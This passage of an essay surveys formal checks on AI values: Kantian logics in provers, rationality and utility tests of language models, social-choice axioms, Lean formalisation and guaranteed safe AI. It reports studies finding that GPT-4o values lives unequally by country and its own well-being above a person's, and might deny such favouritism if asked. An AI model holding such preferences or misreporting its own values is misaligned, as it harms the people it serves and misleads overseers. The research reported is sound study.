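Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, had already written the practical reading on top of Carmo and Jones's deontic logic in Isabelle/HOL, one of the provers that LogiKEy uses. Singh's maxims consist of circumstances, an act and a goal. While working with the prover, Singh discovered that Kant's principle becomes inconsistent if it applies to maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh therefore excludes such maxims, and found no earlier discussion of the problem in the literature on Kant.

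Singh compared three versions on eight tests. The base logic, with no Kantian axiom, failed all eight. A formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976 passed two, and Singh's own passed all eight. The tests make differences between versions easy to see, but Singh's perfect score is weak evidence that this version is the right one, because Singh wrote the tests and checked the version against them during development. One test requires that obligations never conflict, a disputed principle that also caused trouble in Chisholm's puzzle. Another requires the system to be able to prohibit violence, which favours the practical reading.

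Singh's system also forbids lying but allows joking. A lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it, and Singh assumes that nobody would believe a falsehood if everybody told it, but a joke doesn't need to be believed. A harder case is a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. Korsgaard had argued that you may lie, because the murderer is hiding his intentions and supposes that you don't know them, so he would believe you even if everyone lied in such situations.

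Singh's system permits the lie. Singh writes out Korsgaard's assumptions about who believes what, but according to a comment in the proof, they go unused because they are too weak to generate a prohibition. Kant's critics think that if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing people and would search the house anyway. If someone added this as a fact, the lie would defeat its own purpose and fail the practical test. The verdict would then depend on a guess about what murderers would believe.

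Singh defends the choices behind the system by saying that Kantians have nearly settled how to interpret the principle. This seems too optimistic, since *Defending the Traditional Interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature* (2019) responds to five recent critics of the three standard readings. Still, the disputes are open to argument. Korsgaard, for example, defends her choice of reading without appealing to the verdict she wants.

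### Treating people as ends

Kant also stated his principle as the *humanity formula*, which says that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) expresses this formula with models that list an agent's possible actions, what each causes, which effects are goals, and whom each effect helps or harms. A person is an end of an action if some goal benefits her and no goal harms her. The action is permissible if everyone the agent treats as a means is also an end.

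Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of treating someone as a means, and the choice between them can reverse a verdict. Suppose you can divert a runaway tram from a track with five people onto a track with one. On the first definition, you use a person as a means only if something that affects them helps to bring about your goal. The five would survive even if the one person did too, so you aren't using him, and you may divert the tram. On the second definition, you use anyone affected by a direct consequence of your action. His death is a direct consequence, so you are using him, and because none of your goals benefits him, you may not divert the tram. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of definition to whoever builds the model.

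The list of goals matters just as much. Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice's delight. If Celia's happiness is his only goal, the action is impermissible, although it pleases everyone. It is permissible if Alice's happiness is also one of his goals.

False promises are wrong in this system, as they are in Olson's and Singh's. It requires Bob to save Alice from drowning only if a principle of benefiting as many people as possible is added, and it can't explain Kant's view that a talented person shouldn't waste his gifts. Lindner and Bentzen say they are trying only to show that ideas like Kant's are useful in machine ethics, not to interpret him correctly. Olson criticizes them for relying on an informal and subjective notion of how actions affect people. The criticism is fair, because someone who records that an effect harms Alice has already made part of the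 moral judgement.

### Choosing a description

But Olson's logic has to start from a description of the act, and any act has many possible descriptions. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Anscombe called Kant's rule "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description".

Singh gives an example that uses the circumstances: "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." Few people have that name, so their lies would hardly affect anyone's trust, and the maxim passes. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims for this reason. John Doe's plan then becomes lying to get money, which fails. But a maxim then can't mention circumstances that do matter, such as the murderer at the door. Leaving them out also doesn't solve the problem, since people can put convenient details into the purpose, as Karli could with her festival, or into the action.

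Olson grants that the logic might permit Jan's murder if it is described as "karli destroys a collection of cells". Specifying that these cells are Jan wouldn't necessarily help. The cells appear only in the action, so under the universal law everyone who wants a job over a rival destroys *some* collection of cells. Scratching an arm would satisfy that law, so nobody has to murder Karli. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral intuition, and that the logic may therefore reduce the need for intuition without removing it.

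In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) require people to state their reasons as generally as they actually hold them, a remedy that doesn't mention morality. Their example is an ambulance driver who uses the siren because heavy traffic would make him late for a meeting with his boss. This situation is so rare that he could still get away with it if every driver did the same. But if he would also use the siren to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that he wants to be on time for something important. If every driver acted on that reason, the city would crack down, so his plan fails the test.

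This deals well with people who tailor a maxim to excuse themselves. It is harder to use in a machine, because the machine would have to understand which conditions an agent takes to justify an action (McDonald 2022, *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*). A driver who really would misuse the siren only for his boss also still passes the test, although it is hard to see why narrower reasons would make his conduct any better.

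## What a computer can check about an AI system's values

A proof assistant can confirm that the ambulance driver's maxim leads to a contradiction, but not that the maxim states his real reason. Other attempts to check values by machine similarly combine work that a computer can do with a judgement that someone has to make first. Computers can test whether a system's choices are consistent with one another, whether its outputs satisfy conditions from social choice theory, whether a proof is valid, and whether a program meets a *specification*, a formal statement of what it must do.

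### Bets that lose in any weather

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes testing language models with representation theorems. Under such a theorem, a model's answers satisfy a set of axioms exactly when some objective fits them all. A tester can therefore look for violations of the axioms without knowing which answers are right. If there are none, no further test of the same answers could show them to be irrational by that standard.

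Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. By those figures, a fair price is 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If the model buys half of each ticket, it pays 30 + 25 = 55 cents and gets back 50 cents whatever the weather, so it is certain to lose 5 cents.

If the model gave rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.4, it would pay 50 cents for bets on both and get 50 cents back. Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can guarantee a loss against a set of probabilities if and only if they break the laws of probability. But probabilities of 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain also obey those laws, even if the sky is black with clouds. For a long list of related events, a computer can quickly find the largest loss that a bettor could guarantee. Andrews suggests using the size of that loss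 as a test score or as a penalty in training.

A theorem by Sydney Afriat does the same for spending. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit each day.

| | Apple | Orange | It buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | $8 |

On each day, the model could have bought the other day's basket and had $2 left for more fruit, so no utility function that favours more fruit fits both choices. The contradiction disappears if we count a basket as rejected only when it cost less than 80% of the budget, so the model scores 0.8, where 1 is full consistency. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in a 2023 experiment of this kind, better than people in similar experiments, although the experiment used only two goods and fairly few budgets. A model that always spent its whole budget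 on oranges would also score 1, even if nobody wanted oranges.

Andrews acknowledges that a model that passes every consistency test has some set of probabilities and some utility function, but both could be terrible. The tester also has to decide whose consistency to test. Andrews would give the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't obvious that its probabilities should agree across roles. But it counts against the model if its answers to the same question change with the wording.

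### Bold and timid models

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Across model families and sizes, models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned in writing before answering. Without this reasoning, many failed even basic requirements.

The researchers also steered the models' emotions. Qwen3-4B, a small model, normally gambled whenever the expected winnings exceeded the sure amount, so it would take a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5. When the prompt told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled. Yet this kind of steering only modestly reduced compliance with the axioms. A user would care a great deal whether a bold or a timid model was managing her savings, but a compliance score would hardly help her tell which one she had.

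In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments. All of them were averse to risk, to degrees that varied by company. Buchanan and Foster then retrained an open model to match risk attitudes they had picked in advance, and it matched them very precisely. A bank could therefore give its model almost any attitude to risk, but the axioms don't determine which one its customers should want.

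Testers must also choose the axioms. Andrews describes a third test, based on a theorem by Echenique and Saito, that checks probabilities and utilities together. A preference for known odds over unknown ones, as in Ellsberg's urn, fails this test. Tak and colleagues found this preference almost everywhere in the reasoning models' choices. Some people would call it a fault and others would call it sensible caution, and weaker sets of axioms allow it.

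### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for the utility functions that language models already have. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one from each pair. Utility functions fitted the answers of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes were circular, with the model preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and the utility of a lottery was close to the average utility of its prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

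The preferences were often objectionable. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny favouring any country if asked directly. Nearly everyone would reject these preferences, although they pass the tests of coherence rather well.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest retraining models so that their utilities match those of a citizens' assembly. They simulated an assembly from US census profiles and found that retraining a model to match it reduced political bias. But someone has to decide who sits in the assembly and how to combine its members' preferences, which raises again the problems Harsanyi and Arrow worked on.

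Several later studies dispute that such preferences are stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, when Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let GPT-4o answer that it was indifferent, it valued lives in different countries equally. A forced choice between A and B builds in a kind of completeness, since a model with no preference must still pick a letter. In surveys about social values, trivial changes such as reversing the order of the answers often shifted models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

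The exchange rates are also sensitive to how they are calculated. Mazeika and colleagues model the utility of saving N lives in a country as a ln N + b. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between their lives is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a. Increasing b₁ − b₂ by 0.9a therefore multiplies the rate by about 2.5.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices five models made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task at all. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would move a rate of ten American lives to about four or about 25. Rewording the question had a much smaller effect.

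*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over to new cases. If a model would rather save a species than receive a parrot, it should also prefer saving the species and its habitat to receiving the parrot. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and had models compare each version with 30 other outcomes. On average, the models' preference for the outcome rose or held steady across all seven versions in only 59.5% of the comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. But when the models directly compared two versions of the same outcome, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

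This test is strict because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the curves did rise overall, so Mazeika and colleagues seem right that models' preferences have a direction. Their claim that coherence grows with size looks weaker, because GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3% to 58.2% but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

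Even a stable ranking might not guide what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that utilities fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94.4% of their choices on pairs left out of the fitting. But it also reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour.

A defender of the models could answer Trhlik and colleagues by redescribing the outcomes, as people do with regret in Allais's example. Perhaps choosing whom to save in a news article is a different act from choosing in a video script. The tester has to decide whether to accept this redescription, and so whether the shift is an inconsistency or a reasonable response to the situation. I would not accept it for exchange rates between lives, but that is a moral judgment, not a finding from the data.

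### Asking a chatbot to pass Arrow's conditions

A system can have coherent preferences and still ignore everyone it affects. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes to test for this by treating the whole system as a voting rule that takes a user's request and statements of what various groups want, and returns an answer. Its example is a chatbot that advises school students on university courses. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and eight institutions each want to feature prominently.

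A tester can count how often the answers violate an axiom. *Participation* requires that no group does worse by stating its preferences than by staying silent. A tester could run the chatbot with and without the parents' statement and see which answer the parents prefer. The Pareto condition is harder to test, because nobody can compare an answer with every other possible answer. Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing it with the answer the chatbot gives when it ignores all the groups. If everyone prefers that answer, consulting the groups has made the result worse for all of them.

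Some axioms are too easy to satisfy. *Anonymity* requires the system to treat all groups alike, so a chatbot that ignores every group satisfies it. Bachmann and colleagues also doubt that anonymity is desirable here, since an AI system may affect some groups much more than others.

The tests also depend on knowing which of two answers a group prefers. To compare thousands of answers, testers would probably need a reward model for each group. If they trained it in the usual way on comparisons by the group's members, it would rank answers roughly by the Borda rule, so the test results would already depend on a voting rule.

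Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, describe a problem in which following a condition perfectly leads to decisions that violate it. Suppose a charity's founders accept only two kinds of decision. In an ordinary year, the charity must award a grant under the rule "always award it". In a year of shortage, it must refuse the grant under the rule "never award it". A program designed to comply will award the grant in ordinary years and refuse it in shortages. But it is then following a third rule, "award it unless there is a shortage", which the founders don't accept, so each decision breaks their condition even though the outcome is the one they required.

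The example is artificial, but the paradox can arise when a condition concerns both an outcome and the rule that produced it. Someone who wants fair procedures as well as fair results, as Diamond did with the kidney, might set such a condition. The paradox can't arise if the condition concerns only the rule, or only the situation and the outcome.

Abramowitz and Mattei also distinguish "the outcome must be Pareto-optimal" from "the rule must be Pareto-efficient". A tester can check the first requirement one answer at a time. The second covers the system's answers to every possible input, so no sample of answers can establish it.

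### Nearly a million lines of Lean

A proof can cover every input. Lean, like Isabelle/HOL, is software that checks each step of a proof, but translating ordinary mathematics into its language used to take experts a lot of time. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library in which language models do this translation for research on subjects such as auctions, matching markets and social choice. By July 2026 the library contained 20 fully formalized papers and 4 partly formalized ones, in 986,391 lines of code. Garg co-wrote 14 of the 20 fully formalized papers but wrote none of the Lean code.

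Formalizing one paper used about a week's allowance on a subscription that costs $200 a month. At the standard price per token, the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost some $16,000, or around $900 each. None of the papers had a fatal mistake, but several had minor errors or unstated assumptions. For instance, one strict inequality held only if certain probabilities stayed away from 0 and 1, an assumption the paper left unstated. Some true theorems had incorrect proofs, which the language model replaced.

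Lean confirms that a theorem follows from the definitions as written. Suppose a translator of Arrow's theorem defines a dictatorship as a rule under which, on every occasion, the group's ranking matches some member's. Arrow meant that the same member must prevail on every occasion. A rule that followed Ann one day and Bob the next would be a dictatorship by the translator's definition but not by Arrow's. Lean would check proofs about either definition, and someone who read only the word "dictatorship" would not notice the difference.

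For this reason, Garg's system collects each paper's definitions and theorems in a short file, which a person can compare with the original without reading the proofs. One language model also translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics, and another compares the result with the paper. But people have done very little of the checking so far. Knowing where to stop is also hard, because checking a theorem about convex functions means checking how the library defines "convex". Garg is unsure whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard learning method, matches what researchers mean by it.

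In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) measured how often a translation passes the software's checks but changes the meaning. Their system translates a text, checks the result and revises it up to five times.

| | Software accepts it | Accepted, and a language model finds it faithful | Correct, according to people who checked a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate mathematics | 91.4% | 75.6% | 60% |
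| Everyday inferences | 99.7% | 63.3% | 52% |

The second row is more worrying for arguments about values, which are mostly in everyday language. Nearly every translation passed, but about half were wrong. Revising a translation to satisfy the software can also change its meaning. In one case the system added the unstated premise that someone was human, and the language model checking for such changes missed it.

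### Proofs about programs and proofs about the world

Some researchers want proofs about what AI systems do in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose adding three parts to an AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

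An insulin pump for a diabetic such as Hal might have the specification that his blood sugar never falls below 4 mmol/L. In the world model, one dose lowers it by at most 3. If the pump gives a dose only when the reading is 7 or more, and waits for each dose to take full effect, no dose can bring him below 7 − 3 = 4, which completes the proof. But if Hal has been running and a dose lowers his blood sugar by 4, it may fall to 3. The proof would still be valid, because it assumes that the world model is correct.

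Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to models of the world, not to the world itself, and that for the most serious threats we have neither good enough models nor enough data about the starting conditions. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body. Supporters of formal verification can reply that a model may be deliberately pessimistic. A designer could assume that a dose lowers Hal's blood sugar by up to 5 and have the pump wait for a reading of 9 before dosing. That works for a pump, although Hal is treated less often. But for a system that advises a government, a model pessimistic enough to be safe might rule out every action.

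A separate difficulty is that writing the specification can require contested value judgments. Few people would object to keeping Hal's blood sugar above 4, but a specification that told the government's adviser to avoid harm would need weights for different people's losses and some view about people who don't yet exist. A short program can check whether a risk score has equal false positive rates, but a court must first decide that those are the rates to equalize. If a company leaves its principles in ordinary English, checking whether a system follows them requires interpretation. For example, the models that judged answers against OpenAI's specification often disagreed.

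Verification has made the most progress on properties that are easy to state, but even these can be slow to verify. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel.

Suppose an engineer proves that a program, running one thread at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a given size. A memory error occurs when a program uses memory it shouldn't, for example by reading past the end of a list. Programmers can define this exactly, and almost nobody wants it to happen, so the proof settles a question people care about. But the engineer chose to cover only single threads and inputs of limited size, and a program without memory errors can still turn down a loan application for a bad reason.

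### When an AI system writes the philosophy

Language models can also produce arguments about what the specification should contain. Suppose one offers a new argument in population ethics. Once someone translates it into a formal language, a proof assistant can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and other software can search for a contradiction among them.

Checking a proof by computer also brings out hidden premises. Harsanyi relied on the unstated assumption that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. A proof assistant would have rejected that step until he stated the assumption or found another way to prove it. Contradictions can be just as hard to spot. In 2016 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo reported that an automated prover had found one in the axioms of Kurt Gödel's 1970 argument for the existence of God. Dana Scott's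 version, which changes one definition, is consistent, but that doesn't show that its axioms are true.

A proof assistant can't check whether the premises are true or whether the translation is faithful. To use Olson's logic, someone had to assume that lenders stop believing promises if anybody lies, and decide whether to describe a murder as destroying a collection of cells. If a language model both makes these choices and writes the proof, readers may trust the conclusion more than they should because a computer has checked the proof.

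Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, worries that AI systems may be much worse at philosophy than at other things. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he compared this to the image generators of the time, which could draw a convincing face but put six fingers on a hand. Bad philosophy is much harder to recognize than an extra finger, and Dai has argued elsewhere that we don't understand what makes philosophical reasoning good, so it is unclear what developers should train for. If AI speeds up technology but not philosophy, people may make irreversible decisions about the future based on bad arguments.

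Formal checking addresses part of this worry because a machine can reliably find an invalid step in an argument. Formal checking cannot detect a false premise that sounds right, which is the kind of mistake Dai fears most.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI safety, is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He agrees that conceptual work is harder to evaluate than experiments, but argues that people can examine how a system arrived at an argument as well as the argument itself, and that AI systems that are good at experiments could help develop better ways of overseeing conceptual work. This seems reasonable, although it assumes that a system that reasons honestly about experiments will also reason honestly about ethics, where people are less likely to notice mistakes.

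Proofs that are easy to produce could also help people choose premises, though only indirectly. A philosopher who is unsure about one of Arrhenius's conditions could ask a system for a hundred of its consequences, each with a checked proof, and might find one that she can't accept. She would be applying Sen's test by looking for cases that show whether her judgement is basic. But the condition may have thousands of consequences, and the system's choice of which hundred to show her can influence whether she gives up the condition.
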